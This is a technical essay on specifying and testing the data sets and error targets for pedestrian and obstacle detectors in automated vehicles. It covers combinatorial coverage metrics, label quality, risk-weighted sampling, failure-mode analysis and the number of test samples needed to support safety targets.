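Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, show how quickly the number of combinations grows for camera faults alone. They sort the faults into five groups and give each fault two or three states. The group for wear and misuse has six faults, including scratches, obstructions and a displaced camera. Their states form 144 combinations, and 108 remain after the impossible ones are removed. The five groups have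 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, which add up to 252 if engineers treat the groups separately. If faults from different groups can occur together, the counts multiply to about 81 million.

The proposal attaches the combinations to an ordinary performance requirement. For example, a detector 50 m from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on or near it, in their correct positions, under every condition in a stated row of the table. This makes it clear where the requirement applies, but the proposal includes no experiments and leaves the choice of which rows to test first to future work.

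A computer can search for harmful combinations of changes without trying them all. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) does this for underwater robots with an algorithm that keeps and recombines the most damaging changes. Such a search finds failures but cannot show that none are left. The definition of visual change also allows engineers to treat frost plus noise as one transformation and ask people about it, which requires another 1,000 pairs of images. Shen and colleagues found that people respond almost identically to several kinds of noise, and likewise to several kinds of blur, so running one experiment for each family saves money. The models responded differently to different kinds of noise, so testers still have to run each kind on the component.

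### Where people see badly

A standard based on human vision is weak in conditions where people see poorly. If people cannot make out a pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit road, that image falls outside the range of changes the detector must tolerate, and the detector can miss the pedestrian and still meet its requirement. Drivers hit people in such conditions, so matching human vision is a modest aim.

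With Gaussian noise, the three best models in the study by Shen and colleagues were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. The experiments gave people only 200 milliseconds per image, to make the comparison with a network fair. A driver who watches a shape move for two seconds can recognise far more than someone who glimpses a still photograph, so the measured limits probably understate what an attentive driver can do. They may also overstate it, because choosing between "car" and "not car" is easier than finding an unexpected pedestrian in a busy street.

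Hu and colleagues present human performance as a minimum. A component that replaces a driver's eyes should handle image changes that do not impair human perception, and developers can demand more. Read this way, the requirement is sound but covers only part of the problem. For unlit roads, engineers have to derive the target from the stopping distance, as they did for the detection range, and may need lidar, radar or a thermal camera to meet it.

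## What must a data set contain to cover the operating domain?

When 13 classifiers failed their robustness requirements, Hu and colleagues blamed gaps in the training data. To fill such gaps, developers first need to know which kinds of image the data must contain. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers record this in data set requirements.

The central requirement is domain coverage, the degree to which the data contain the kinds of input that the ODD can produce. Inputs on which errors do more harm also need more data, and risk analysis must determine how much more. Once developers have the data, they must check them against the requirements and quantify the remaining uncertainty from sources such as sensor noise or differences between training and test images.

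ISO 26262 names four methods that software testers can use to derive test cases: analysing the requirements, dividing inputs into classes that should behave alike, testing boundary values, and guessing where errors are likely. Salay and Czarnecki find that all four work for machine learning given a partial specification, and they apply them to the whole data set, not only the tests.

### From a vocabulary of the road to a table of cells

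Engineers can start from an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the roads, users and conditions that a vehicle may meet. Czarnecki uses one that divides the road environment into road structure, road users, animals, other obstacles and environmental conditions. An ontology works as a checklist for cases that engineers might otherwise miss. For example, the heading "animals" may remind them of guide dogs.

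From the ontology, the engineers choose factors that could affect the component and divide each into a few values. For a pedestrian detector, the result might look like this:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Daylight, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Place | Residential street, main road, junction, country road |
| Distance | Up to 10 m, 10–25 m, 25–50 m, over 50 m |
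| Part hidden | None, up to a third, up to two thirds, more |
| Person | Small child, older child, adult, adult with a large load |
| Posture | Walking, running, standing, sitting |
| Clothing | Light, medium, dark, reflective |

The values of a factor should cover every possibility without overlapping. The values in the weather row overlap because rain and fog can occur together, so the engineers need a rule for such cases or a separate factor for visibility. The posture row has no value for a person lying in the road, so a data set could fill every cell of this table without including an image of one.

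Engineers also choose each range expecting the component to behave similarly throughout it. If a detector begins to miss people at 35 m, the range from 25 to 50 m mixes easy images with hard ones, and the average error rate for the range doesn't accurately describe either group. The engineers should then split the range.

Boundary-value testing has to be adapted for neural networks. In ordinary software, programmers often make mistakes at limits, for instance by writing "<" where they need "≤", so testers choose inputs on both sides. A neural network has no line of code that changes its behaviour at a particular distance, but the data set should still include samples near the limits of the component's assumptions, such as people at 9.5 m and 10.5 m when the detector must find everyone within 10 m. It should also cover the edge of the class. Czarnecki asks for near-hit and near-miss examples,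 which for this detector could be a woman pushing a bicycle (just inside the pedestrian class) and a mannequin at the kerb (just outside it).

A full combination takes one value from each row, such as a small child running across a main road on an unlit night in fog, 25–50 m away, fully visible and in dark clothing. Eight factors with four values each give 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. A ninth such factor would quadruple the number.

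### Requiring pairs or triples

Combinatorial coverage is a less demanding requirement. The engineers choose a small number t and require the data to contain every combination of values of any t factors. With n factors of v values each, the number of cells to fill is

C(n, t) · vᵗ

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of n. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4² = 16 pairs of values, which makes 448 cells. They form 56 triples with 4³ = 64 combinations each, which makes 3,584 cells. The t-way coverage of a data set is the share of these cells that contain at least one image. Filling them is easier than the numbers suggest, because every image belongs to 28 of the pair cells and 56 of the triple cells at once.

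The case for a small t comes from conventional software. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, cites studies in which one or two parameters caused most failures and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. Tests that include every pair of parameter values would then trigger most faults. Nobody has established that the errors of pedestrian detectors follow the same pattern, and there is reason to doubt it. Darkness, rain and dark clothing each reduce contrast, and a detector that copes with any two may fail when all three are present.

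A data set can cover every pair of conditions without ever showing night, rain and dark clothing together. It might contain a person in light clothing on a rainy night, one in dark clothing on a dry night, and one in dark clothing on a rainy day. These images include night with rain, night with dark clothing, and rain with dark clothing, but nobody in dark clothing on a rainy night. Covering every combination of three conditions would require that image, but could still miss combinations of four.

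NIST's measures also show where pair coverage is weak. The example in the draft has four factors with two values each, which gives 6 pairs of factors and 24 pairs of values. Put in terms of pedestrians, it is equivalent to a data set of four images:

| Weather | Light | Visibility of the person | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Day | Full | Standing |
| Dry | Night | Partly hidden | Standing |
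| Dry | Night | Partly hidden | Walking |
| Rain | Day | Full | Walking |

These images contain 19 of the 24 pairs, or 79%. The missing pairs are rain at night, rain with a partly hidden person, rain with a standing person, a partly hidden person by day and a fully visible person at night. Kuhn and colleagues also report the share of factor pairs that are complete, here two out of six, and the lowest coverage of any factor pair, here 50% for light and visibility. They consider the lowest value particularly important because a high total can hide a poorly covered factor pair. In this example, every person at night is partly hidden and every person by day is fully visible, so one cannot tell from the data whether darkness or occlusion causes an error.

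### How many images in each cell?

One image for each combination of conditions is enough to reveal a fault that occurs every time. If a program always crashes when it receives a certain pair of values, one test with that pair will trigger the crash. But a detector may find 95 out of 100 people in rain at night, so one successful detection is weak evidence that it works reliably in those conditions.

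Engineers can choose the number of test images from the error rate they want to rule out. If a detector makes no mistake on n independent images, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on such images is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes 300 images without a mistake. Any two factors in the table have 16 pairs of values, so testing each pair on 300 images takes at least 4,800 images. Testing each triple this way takes at least 19,200, and each full combination about 19.7 million. The first two totals assume a perfectly balanced collection, and none of the three is nearly large enough to verify the miss probability of 10⁻⁹ in Czarnecki's sample requirement. No comparable formula gives the number of training images, which developers have to find by experiment. Czarnecki lists "how much data is enough?" as an unsolved challenge.

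Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, built the number of images into the coverage measure. Experts give each value a whole-number weight, and a cell must contain as many images as the product of its weights. If night and rain both have weight 3, the cell for rainy nights needs nine images. For combinations of k factors, the coverage is

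cov = Σ min(n_c, w_c) / Σ w_c

where the sums run over all cells c, n_c is the number of images in a cell and w_c the number it needs. Because the formula ignores surplus images, ten thousand pictures of sunny streets cannot make up for a shortage at night.

The experts can also state which combinations are impossible, and these drop out of the total. With such rules, computing the coverage of full combinations exactly becomes extremely hard, because someone has to count all the combinations that the rules allow. For pairs or triples, a computer only has to check each cell. Cheng and colleagues give an example with 20 factors of three values each, which has about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. (They print 10,260 for triples, but the formula gives 1,140 × 27 = 30,780.)

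A rule that excludes a combination of conditions needs as much care as a necessary condition. For example, "no pedestrians on a motorway" would reduce the number of combinations the data set must cover, but it would also exclude people who get out of broken-down cars.

Cheng and colleagues tried the method on images for a detector of vehicles ahead. They described each image by weather, which had three values, and by five factors with two values each: lane curvature, number of lanes, current lane, whether there was a vehicle ahead, and whether there was an oncoming vehicle. Starting from five images, an optimisation program repeatedly chose the combination that would add the most missing pairs of values, and a driving simulator produced the image. Six new images were enough to cover all 69 possible pairs, although the 11 images together contain at most 11 of the 72 possible full combinations.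 The experiment shows that software can find and fill gaps automatically, but it did not test whether the new images revealed or prevented any errors.

### Whether coverage predicts errors

A useful coverage measure should identify inputs on which the component is likely to fail. Researchers have tested this by comparing two data sets. If A is the training data and B the test data, the set difference coverage is

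SDCCᵗ(B, A) = |Bᵗ \ Aᵗ| / |Bᵗ|

where Aᵗ and Bᵗ are the t-way combinations of values in each set. It is 0 if every combination in the test data also occurs in the training data, and 1 if none does. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, illustrate the use of coverage differences for predicting how well a model trained on one data set will perform on another.

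Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, measured the relationship on handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotation angles. They described every image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and its region on a map of compressed images. To make the map, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and they divided the map into 25 square regions. They then separated out the test images with at least one pair of factor values that no upright training digit had.

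| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Share of test pairs absent from upright digits | Accuracy, all pairs seen | Accuracy, some pair unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

At every angle, the network's accuracy was 12 to 31 percentage points lower on images with an unseen pair. Coverage was therefore a good way to identify difficult test images, but it did not guarantee high accuracy on the others. The network recognised only 49% of the digits at 45° even when it had seen all their pairs, compared with 99% of upright digits.

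The share of unseen pairs also did not predict overall accuracy, staying between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Cody and colleagues based their reported correlation on the opposite difference, the share of pairs in the upright digits that are absent from the rotated ones. This share rose steadily from 4% to 28%. Developers can use it as a warning that two data sets differ, but it does not measure what the training data lack.

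The experiment also gives direct evidence that coverage depends on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the region, they found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotation hardly changes a digit's loop or its amount of ink. They added the region because they knew they would rotate the images. Engineers who list factors for a road vehicle do not know in advance which change will matter, and the coverage measure has no cells for factors they did not foresee.

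A learned factor such as the region partly answers this objection because nobody has to name the property it captures. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) takes a similar approach, using a learned measure of image similarity. However, a collection team can look for "rain at night" but not for "region 17", so when a region is empty, someone has to examine the images in neighbouring regions and work out what they have in common.

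### Coverage inside the network

Testers of conventional software also measure how much of a program their tests have run. The counterpart for a neural network is neuron coverage, the share of artificial neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. Salay and Czarnecki list it among the possible replacements for code coverage in ISO 26262, but add that any new test image must still meet the data set requirements. Without that condition, testers could raise neuron coverage with images of scenes that could not occur on a road.

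The simplest version of neuron coverage is too easy to satisfy. If each image activates a tenth of the neurons, independently of the other images, 100 images leave only about 0.003% of the neurons inactive. Stricter versions consider patterns of activity, but a network has far too many patterns to test. Cheng and colleagues similarly criticize applying code coverage criteria to networks, because full coverage is either trivial or unachievable, depending on the type of neuron. They also doubt that such measures bring direct benefits, since engineers cannot assign a meaning to an individual neuron. They still regard the two kinds of coverage as complementary.

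Cody and colleagues report a sharper criticism by Li and colleagues, who claimed that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural inputs and that it favours adversarial inputs, which are manipulated to fool the network. Cody and colleagues reply that their digit experiment "clearly" refutes the claim about natural inputs. However, they measured coverage of factors that describe the images, whereas the work that Li and colleagues criticised largely measured neuron coverage, which is based on activity inside the network. Within the limits above, the experiment supports coverage of descriptive factors, but it does not settle the matter for neuron coverage, which it did not test.

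Measuring coverage of the described world also has practical advantages. A vehicle manufacturer that buys a detector may have no access to its network, but can still examine the data. The manufacturer can also work out what to photograph from an empty cell, but not from an inactive neuron.

### Finding and filling gaps

Shahbeigi and colleagues used situation coverage to build their tables of camera faults, applying the same idea to a camera's condition. Experts start with thirty known sources of camera noise and keep those that change the brightness or position of pixels. They drop those that affect only the frame rate or lose frames, since these do not change the content of the images the detector receives. They also record which of the remaining sources tend to occur together, such as scratches and obstructions. Together, the rows of the finished tables should cover the whole intended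 operating context.

An engineer can see from the tables which conditions lack a requirement or test data, but the method does not fill those gaps. The starting list is also incomplete, omitting, for example, reflections that produce ghost images. Pair coverage would be one way to cope with the roughly 81 million combinations of faults. The 22 sources in the tables, 14 with two states and 8 with three, form only 1,288 pairs of states, including impossible ones.

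Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, use maps to look for gaps in existing data sets. They describe the ODD in six layers: the road network, roadside structures, temporary changes to both, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. They add the vehicle, with its sensors, and the scenarios to these layers. They work out which situations a truck or tram must handle in a city, compare these with the situations in existing data, and then plan recordings of those that are missing. They would repeat the comparison after each recording campaign.

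One comparison matched the GPS positions in two public data sets to the surrounding roads in OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. nuScenes, recorded by car in Boston and Singapore, contained four roundabouts, and TruckScenes, a truck data set from Germany, contained ten. A search within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt found 33 roundabouts that trucks may use and 49 tram crossings. It also found junctions of two roads only about 2.5 m wide, although the legal maximum vehicle width in Europe is about 2.55 m.

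Finding 33 roundabouts where a truck could record does not itself enlarge the data set, and all of them are in one region. A volunteer-made map may be out of date, and the search for narrow junctions could include only roads whose width someone had entered. Kroth and colleagues have recorded selected scenes with a truck, but did not test whether the new data improve a detector.

Their method works best for things that stay in place. They rate the road network as very easy to plan for, the weather as moderately easy, and moving objects and temporary changes as difficult. The layer that contains pedestrians is one of the hardest to cover by planning a route, because a team that drives to a roundabout cannot arrange for a child to run across it.

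*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) describes how industry writes such requirements. Some concern what the labels must include, such as a minimum number of different objects, traffic lights and signs, and how much of each object is hidden. Others concern recording conditions, such as the distance driven in each country, the weather, the light and the type of road. The paper, from the chip company Qualcomm, aims to turn the data set properties in the AI safety standard ISO/PAS 8800 into measurable requirements. It treats closing gaps in the data as a sequence of decisions. After each drive, the planner chooses the next one to meet as many open requirements as possible in the fewest kilometres.

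Driving without a plan fills rare cells very slowly. Suppose it snows during 2% of driving, 5% of driving is on unlit roads at night, and 0.5% of pedestrians use a wheelchair. If these are independent, one pedestrian in 200,000 is a wheelchair user on an unlit road at night in snow. Collecting 300 examples would take about 60 million pedestrian encounters. SoS-VO's *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* makes the general point that coverage can reveal where even large volumes of data are inadequate.

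### Near-duplicates and synthetic images

A cell can contain 300 images and still hold little information if they all come from ten seconds of video of the same man at the same bus stop. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) note in a later NIST draft that earlier combinatorial measures depend only on whether a combination is present. The weights of Cheng and colleagues add a count, but ten nearly identical images still count as ten.

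Statisticians correct for such repetition with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of images, m the number of images of each person, and ρ the correlation between the detector's errors on images of the same person. If 300 images show 10 people 30 times each and ρ is 0.9, they are worth about 11 independent images. A perfect score on 11 images rules out only error rates above about 24%, not above 1%.

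A requirement should count people, streets and days as well as images. Abbaspour and colleagues mention a minimum number of different objects, which partly does this. Developers should also keep all images of one encounter with a person in the same part of the data. If some are used for training and others for testing, the test partly measures whether the detector remembers that person.

Synthetic images can fill cells whose conditions are too rare or too dangerous to record. Abbaspour and colleagues cite Adver-City, a simulated data set that recreates dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. Salay and Czarnecki suggest generating images from the partial specification, using objects that satisfy a sufficient condition as positive examples and objects that violate a necessary condition as negative ones. If the specification includes an invariance to snow,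 developers can add snow to a labelled photograph and keep its label.

A coverage measure counts a simulated rainy night the same as a real one, although real rain may produce reflections that the simulator leaves out. Conditions generated from the specification also contain its errors. For example, if the sufficient condition describes a standing body, the generated conditions will include no wheelchair users.

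Developers can at least report real and synthetic coverage separately. Where a cell has both kinds of image, they can compare the detector's error rates on each. If the detector misses 2% of people in simulated rain and 9% in real rain, the simulated images are no substitute for real ones. Similar error rates in these cells are only indirect evidence that synthetic images are adequate in a cell that has no real ones.

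### Wrong and disputed labels

Coverage calculations assume the labels are correct. If annotators overlook one pedestrian in 500, the test counts a detection of that pedestrian as a false alarm and does not count a miss. The test data then cannot confirm a miss rate far below 1 in 500. The pedestrians they overlook are probably small, dark or partly hidden, so the errors will be concentrated in the cells that matter most. A data set requirement should therefore set a maximum label error rate and require separate checks for difficult cells.

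Several annotators can label the same image and vote. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 97.2% of the time and a majority vote of five 99.1%. Czarnecki notes that a label may need as many as six independent votes. He also recommends clear instructions, training and checks by experts. Three-dimensional boxes are especially difficult to draw, and annotators may agree on an object's class but not on its box.

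Voting among annotators can correct careless labels, but it can't clarify a vague concept. If annotators split evenly over whether a woman pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, more votes will only confirm the disagreement. Czarnecki regards this as uncertainty about the concept and suggests reducing it with a standard ontology. An ontology could give people pushing bicycles a separate value, which would settle the label but also add a cell that the data set must fill. Whether to add that value still depends on what information the planner needs.

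Developers increasingly use large models to label data automatically. Abbaspour and colleagues report that this saves work and makes labels more consistent, but they still use human experts for difficult cases, such as several people blocking one another from view. Consistent labels can still be wrong. If the labelling model and the detector both miss people in dark coats, the test will not count those misses as errors, and the detector will appear to perform better than it does.

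### Letting the model's uncertainty guide collection

The component itself can help find gaps that nobody listed. In Salay and Czarnecki's data harvesting pattern, the vehicle records inputs for which the detector has low confidence, and people analyse them later to improve the data set. For example, if a cluster of these inputs shows people carrying large umbrellas, the engineers could add a value for them. Abbaspour and colleagues describe an industrial version, the "data flywheel", in which developers flag wrong predictions and labels in operation, correct the labels, retrain the model and deploy it again.

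This method finds only the mistakes that the detector makes with low confidence. If the detector confidently classifies a person in a costume as a statue, or misses the person entirely, the vehicle has no uncertain detection to record. Salay and Czarnecki warn that one common measure of confidence, the distance from a classifier's decision boundary, is less reliable for rarer inputs, which developers need most. They suggest Bayesian methods, which estimate the uncertainty in the model's parameters. They also cite a proposal to run two different driving systems in one vehicle and record when they disagree, although this would miss any mistake that both make.

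Czarnecki therefore combines uncertainty with coverage and diversity, the cost of collection and labelling, and risk when choosing data. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses coverage to select data with combinations of factor values that occur in the unlabelled data but not in the labelled data. This selection does not depend on the model's confidence, so it can include an image that the model gets wrong with high confidence. But the method needs an image's factor values before anyone pays to label it. Recording equipment can supply the time and place cheaply, whereas a person or another learned model usually has to identify posture and clothing from the image.

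## How should risk decide which inputs get more data and stricter targets?

The same mistake can be harmless on one kind of input and fatal on another. An input risk profile ranks kinds of input by how much harm engineers expect errors on them to cause. Czarnecki treats risk profiling and domain coverage as the two requirements on the data. A separate document, the operational profile, lists how often each kind of input occurs when the vehicle drives in its ODD.

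The two profiles meet in a formula for the total risk:

R = Σ p_c · e_c · h_c

The sum runs over the kinds of input, c. The operational profile gives the share p_c of each kind, e_c is the detector's error rate on it, and h_c is the average harm per error. The table applies the formula to 100,000 pedestrian encounters, using invented numbers.

| | Daylight | Unlit night |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 98,000 | 2,000 |
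| Miss rate | 0.1% | 3% |
| Misses | 98 | 60 |
| Harm per miss | 1 | 5 |
| Total harm | 98 | 300 |

Unlit roads at night account for 2% of the encounters but 38% of the misses and 75% of the harm. Halving the miss rate at night would remove more harm (150 units) than eliminating every daytime miss (98 units).

Engineers may disagree about the harm weight of 5, but in this example night accounts for more harm than daylight at any weight above about 1.6. The ranking depends more on the miss rates, which are specific to one detector. If a detector missed people equally often in both conditions, 91% of the harm would occur in daylight. Developers can therefore write down p and h before training starts, but they have to recalculate the total after each retraining.

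### Limits on total harm and limits for each person

Inputs with a high harm weight can still get a looser target if they are rare. Suppose a developer allows 100 units of harm per 100,000 encounters and gets the daytime miss rate down to 0.05%. Daytime misses then account for 49 units, and the remaining 51 allow a miss rate of 0.51% at night. The night target is about ten times looser because so few people are out on unlit roads.

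But each of those people would face about 51 times as much expected harm per encounter as a person in daylight. To give everyone the same expected harm, the developer would have to set the night target at a fifth of the daytime rate, which is 0.01%. Salay and Czarnecki require a lower error rate for higher-risk inputs, which fits a limit for each person better than a limit on the total, although they do not define how to measure the risk of an input. A developer needs to decide which limit to impose before setting any targets, and could reasonably impose both.

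### One data set, two demands

Salay and Czarnecki ask for data that are "adequately representative of the input space", which they explain as covering the domain with higher-risk inputs better represented. Giving higher-risk inputs more weight conflicts with being representative in the usual statistical sense. A representative sample of 10,000 encounters from the example would include 200 at night, and the detector would miss about six of them, too few to show what is going wrong. If a sample had 5,000 night encounters, the detector would miss about 150 of them, but the sample would overstate how often the vehicle drives at night.

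Over-sampling night in the training data can also raise the miss rate in daylight. If the total number of images is fixed, every extra night image replaces one taken in daylight. Suppose the change halves the miss rate at night but raises the daytime rate from 0.1% to 0.25%. The added harm in daylight then equals the harm avoided at night.

Another side effect is poor calibration. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the objects it calls pedestrians with 90% confidence are pedestrians. Suppose that in operation 5% of the dark shapes beside an unlit road are pedestrians, but developers add so many night pedestrians that the share in the training data is 50%. The odds that a shape is a pedestrian are 1 to 19 in operation and 1 to 1 in the data, so a detector that has learned the training data well overstates the odds by a factor of 19. When it reports 90% confidence, the true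 probability is about 32%. When it reports 50%, the true probability is 5%, which means 19 false alarms for every real pedestrian. Developers can correct this by dividing the detector's odds by 19, if they know the true share. They can also avoid most of the problem by adding whole night scenes, with their lamp posts and bushes, instead of only pedestrians.

Over-sampled test data give a misleading average, but this is easy to repair. With 5,000 encounters in daylight and 5,000 at night, the detector from the example would miss 5 and 150 people, an overall rate of 1.55%. To estimate the rate on the road, testers multiply each result by its share in operation divided by its share in the test:

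- daylight: 0.98 / 0.50 = 1.96
- night: 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04

The weighted number of misses is 5 × 1.96 + 150 × 0.04 = 15.8, or 0.158% of the encounters, the same rate as in the first table.

To correct for simulations that deliberately produce dangerous situations, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) recommends weighting each hazardous result by P(s)/Q(s), where P(s) is the probability of situation s in normal operation and Q(s) is its probability in the simulation. Dietterich's example is a system that detects runways. A search that concentrated on likely failures put 57.2% of its samples in regions where the system fails, compared with 0.6% for ordinary random sampling. The failure probability estimated from the search was 0.58%, close to the random-sampling result, but the search gave engineers far more failures to study.

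The correction is accurate only if the operational profile is accurate. If unlit nights actually make up 4% of encounters, the miss rate on the road is 0.216%. Each daytime miss also counts 49 times as much as a night miss, and an estimate based on five daytime misses could easily be off by half. Weighting can't correct for kinds of input that the test leaves out, such as a person lying in the road.

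There is some evidence that adding dangerous cases to the training data helps. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a method that changes the movements of nearby vehicles in recorded scenes to make a learned driving system fail. The changes increased collisions by 376%. After developers retrained the system on the original data plus the new cases, collisions fell to 17.7% of cases. The system turns sensor data directly into driving, so these results do not show how much perception alone improved.

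### From hazards to harm weights

The harm weight has to come from an analysis of what the vehicle does after an error. Safety engineers have a standard method for this, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list the ways a component can fail, find the causes and effects of each, rank the failures by probability and severity, and then act on the worst, as *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) applies FMEA to confusions between traffic signs. Reading a 60 km/h limit as 120 km/h could lead to dangerous speeding, so that confusion deserves more attention than one that makes the car drive too slowly.

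The Waterloo group published a version for classifiers, called C-FMEA, in 2019. Engineers start from a confusion matrix, a table with the true classes in the rows and the reported classes in the columns, so they cannot overlook a possible confusion. They add broader classes, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", which the component can report when it is unsure. For each cell, they then use the driving policy to work out the added risk and the lost progress. The cells below are based on a simple policy under which the car yields to pedestrians and ignores background objects.

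| True object | Report | Response | Added risk | Lost progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Yields | None | None |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian or cyclist | Slows and prepares for either | Small | Small |
| Pedestrian | Background | Drives on | Large | None |
| Mannequin | Pedestrian | Waits | Small | Large |

The ranking depends on the planner as much as on the detector. Reporting a pedestrian as a cyclist would be fairly harmless if the car braked for both the same way. In the Tempe crash, confusing classes was dangerous because the software used the label to predict the woman's path. Developers therefore have to repeat the analysis whenever they change the planner, even if the detector stays the same.

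In their 2021 safety-case template, Salay and colleagues split the probability of a crash caused by perception into three factors:

P(crash) = P(scenario) · P(misperception | scenario) · P(crash | scenario, misperception)

Their running example is a car waiting to turn left at a junction. If it repeatedly fails to detect an oncoming vehicle, or misjudges its speed, it may turn too early. Suppose the scenario has a probability of 10⁻³, the hazardous sequence of errors has a probability of 10⁻⁴ in that scenario, and the errors lead to a crash with a probability of 0.1. The overall probability of a crash is then 10⁻⁸, which is 10,000 times lower than the probability of the errors. A perception component can thus have a looser target than the vehicle if the situations in which its errors matter are rare. Engineers can also assume that the errors always lead to a crash, which is simpler and more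 cautious.

They then break the misperception rate down by light, weather and other conditions that affect perception, and weight each part by how often those conditions occur. Multiplying separate frequencies works only for independent conditions. Rain, for instance, reduces visibility and makes roads slippery, so a detector may perform worst when the car needs the most distance to stop. An engineer who multiplied the average frequencies of poor visibility and slippery roads would underestimate how often they coincide.

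A list of hazards may also be incomplete. Salay and colleagues suggest reserving part of the permitted risk for scenarios that nobody listed. NHTSA's typology of pre-crash scenarios covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, so the reserve could be based on the remaining 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human drivers apply to automated ones. The assumption is doubtful for perception, because an automated vehicle might mistake a shadow for an obstacle and brake hard, which few human drivers do.

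### Errors that leave the safe actions unchanged

The rule that an error is harmless if it leaves the permitted actions unchanged belongs to *PURSS* (2020), which adapts Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to perceptual uncertainty. With s for the true situation, s′ for the reported one and Safe(s) for the set of permitted actions, Czarnecki writes the rule as

Safe(s) = Safe(s′)

If the system reports a pedestrian walking slowly in the lane as standing still, the error makes no difference because the car has to stop either way.

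Even when the two sets differ, an error is dangerous only if Safe(s′) contains an action that Safe(s) does not, since the planner may then choose an action that is unsafe in the real situation. On an empty road, for example, the car may continue or stop. If the system reports an obstruction that is not there, only stopping remains. Stopping delays the car but is still safe, provided the rules account for the traffic behind.

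This rule explains why Czarnecki's target is 10⁻⁹ for detecting a lane obstruction but only 10⁻⁴ for distinguishing a vehicle from a static obstruction. Continuing is safe in a clear lane but may be fatal in an obstructed one, whereas a car that cannot identify the type of obstruction can still prepare to stop. The stricter target thus applies to the coarser distinction, which is usually easier to get right.

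The rule has to be applied to a complete driving policy, and the result depends on what that policy permits. The underlying driving rules guarantee no collisions only if everyone follows them. If a pedestrian runs into the road, a perception error that the rules treated as harmless may matter. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, extend the same rules differently. They choose the safety margin around the vehicle so that the probability of needing a larger one stays below a set threshold, which the developer then has to justify.

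### How many samples a target needs

Numerical error targets are unusual for software. ISO 26262 treats every failed software test as serious because programmers can fix any error they know about. But Salay and Czarnecki point out that a learned component normally fails some of its tests. The acceptable error rate therefore has to follow from the safety requirement and its integrity level, and someone has to show that the component achieves it.

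The 3/n rule for error-free tests also gives the amount of test data that a target needs. It comes from the probability of seeing no errors in n independent samples, which is (1 − p)ⁿ for a true error rate p. Requiring this to be at most 0.05 gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A target of 10⁻⁴ therefore takes about 30,000 independent samples without an error, and a target of 10⁻⁹ takes three billion. If a test vehicle produced one independent sample every second, day and night, collecting three billion would take 95 years. With one error, the factor of 3 rises to about 4.7, so the target of 10⁻⁴ needs 47,000 samples.

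The sample counts apply separately to each kind of input that has its own target. Thirty thousand samples in daylight provide no evidence about unlit roads, and thousands of video frames of one pedestrian count as far fewer independent samples. Even so, a large developer could plausibly test the distinction between vehicles and static obstructions to 10⁻⁴ in the conditions that matter most, although no one could test for lane obstructions to 10⁻⁹ this way.

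Salay and colleagues use a different formula to allow for sampling error. If m is the measured rate of hazardous errors in N samples, the upper bound is

m + z · √( m(1 − m) / N )

where z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. For 150 misses in 5,000 night encounters, m is 3% and the bound is 3.6%. The formula works well there, but it fails when there are no errors, because m = 0 makes the bound zero for any N. A detector that passed 100 tests would appear to be perfect, although its true error rate could be almost 3% at 95% confidence. Salay and colleagues recommend the formula for more than 30 samples, which is not a sufficient condition for error rates close to zero. Developers should use an exact binomial bound for rare errors.

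### Redundancy and shared failures

Redundancy is the usual response to an impossible test requirement. If a camera, a lidar and a radar each miss an obstruction once in 1,000 encounters and their errors are independent, all three miss it once in a billion. Testers need only about 3,000 error-free samples to support each rate of 10⁻³, so they seem to need 9,000 samples in total instead of three billion. But the car then has to brake when any one of the sensors reports an obstruction, so false alarms from all three add up.

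Almost all of the saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. If heavy snow blinds all three sensors in one encounter in a million, the combined miss rate is at least 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too high. A test of 3,000 samples would almost certainly not include such an encounter. To confirm the combined rate without assuming independence, testers would need the full three billion samples.

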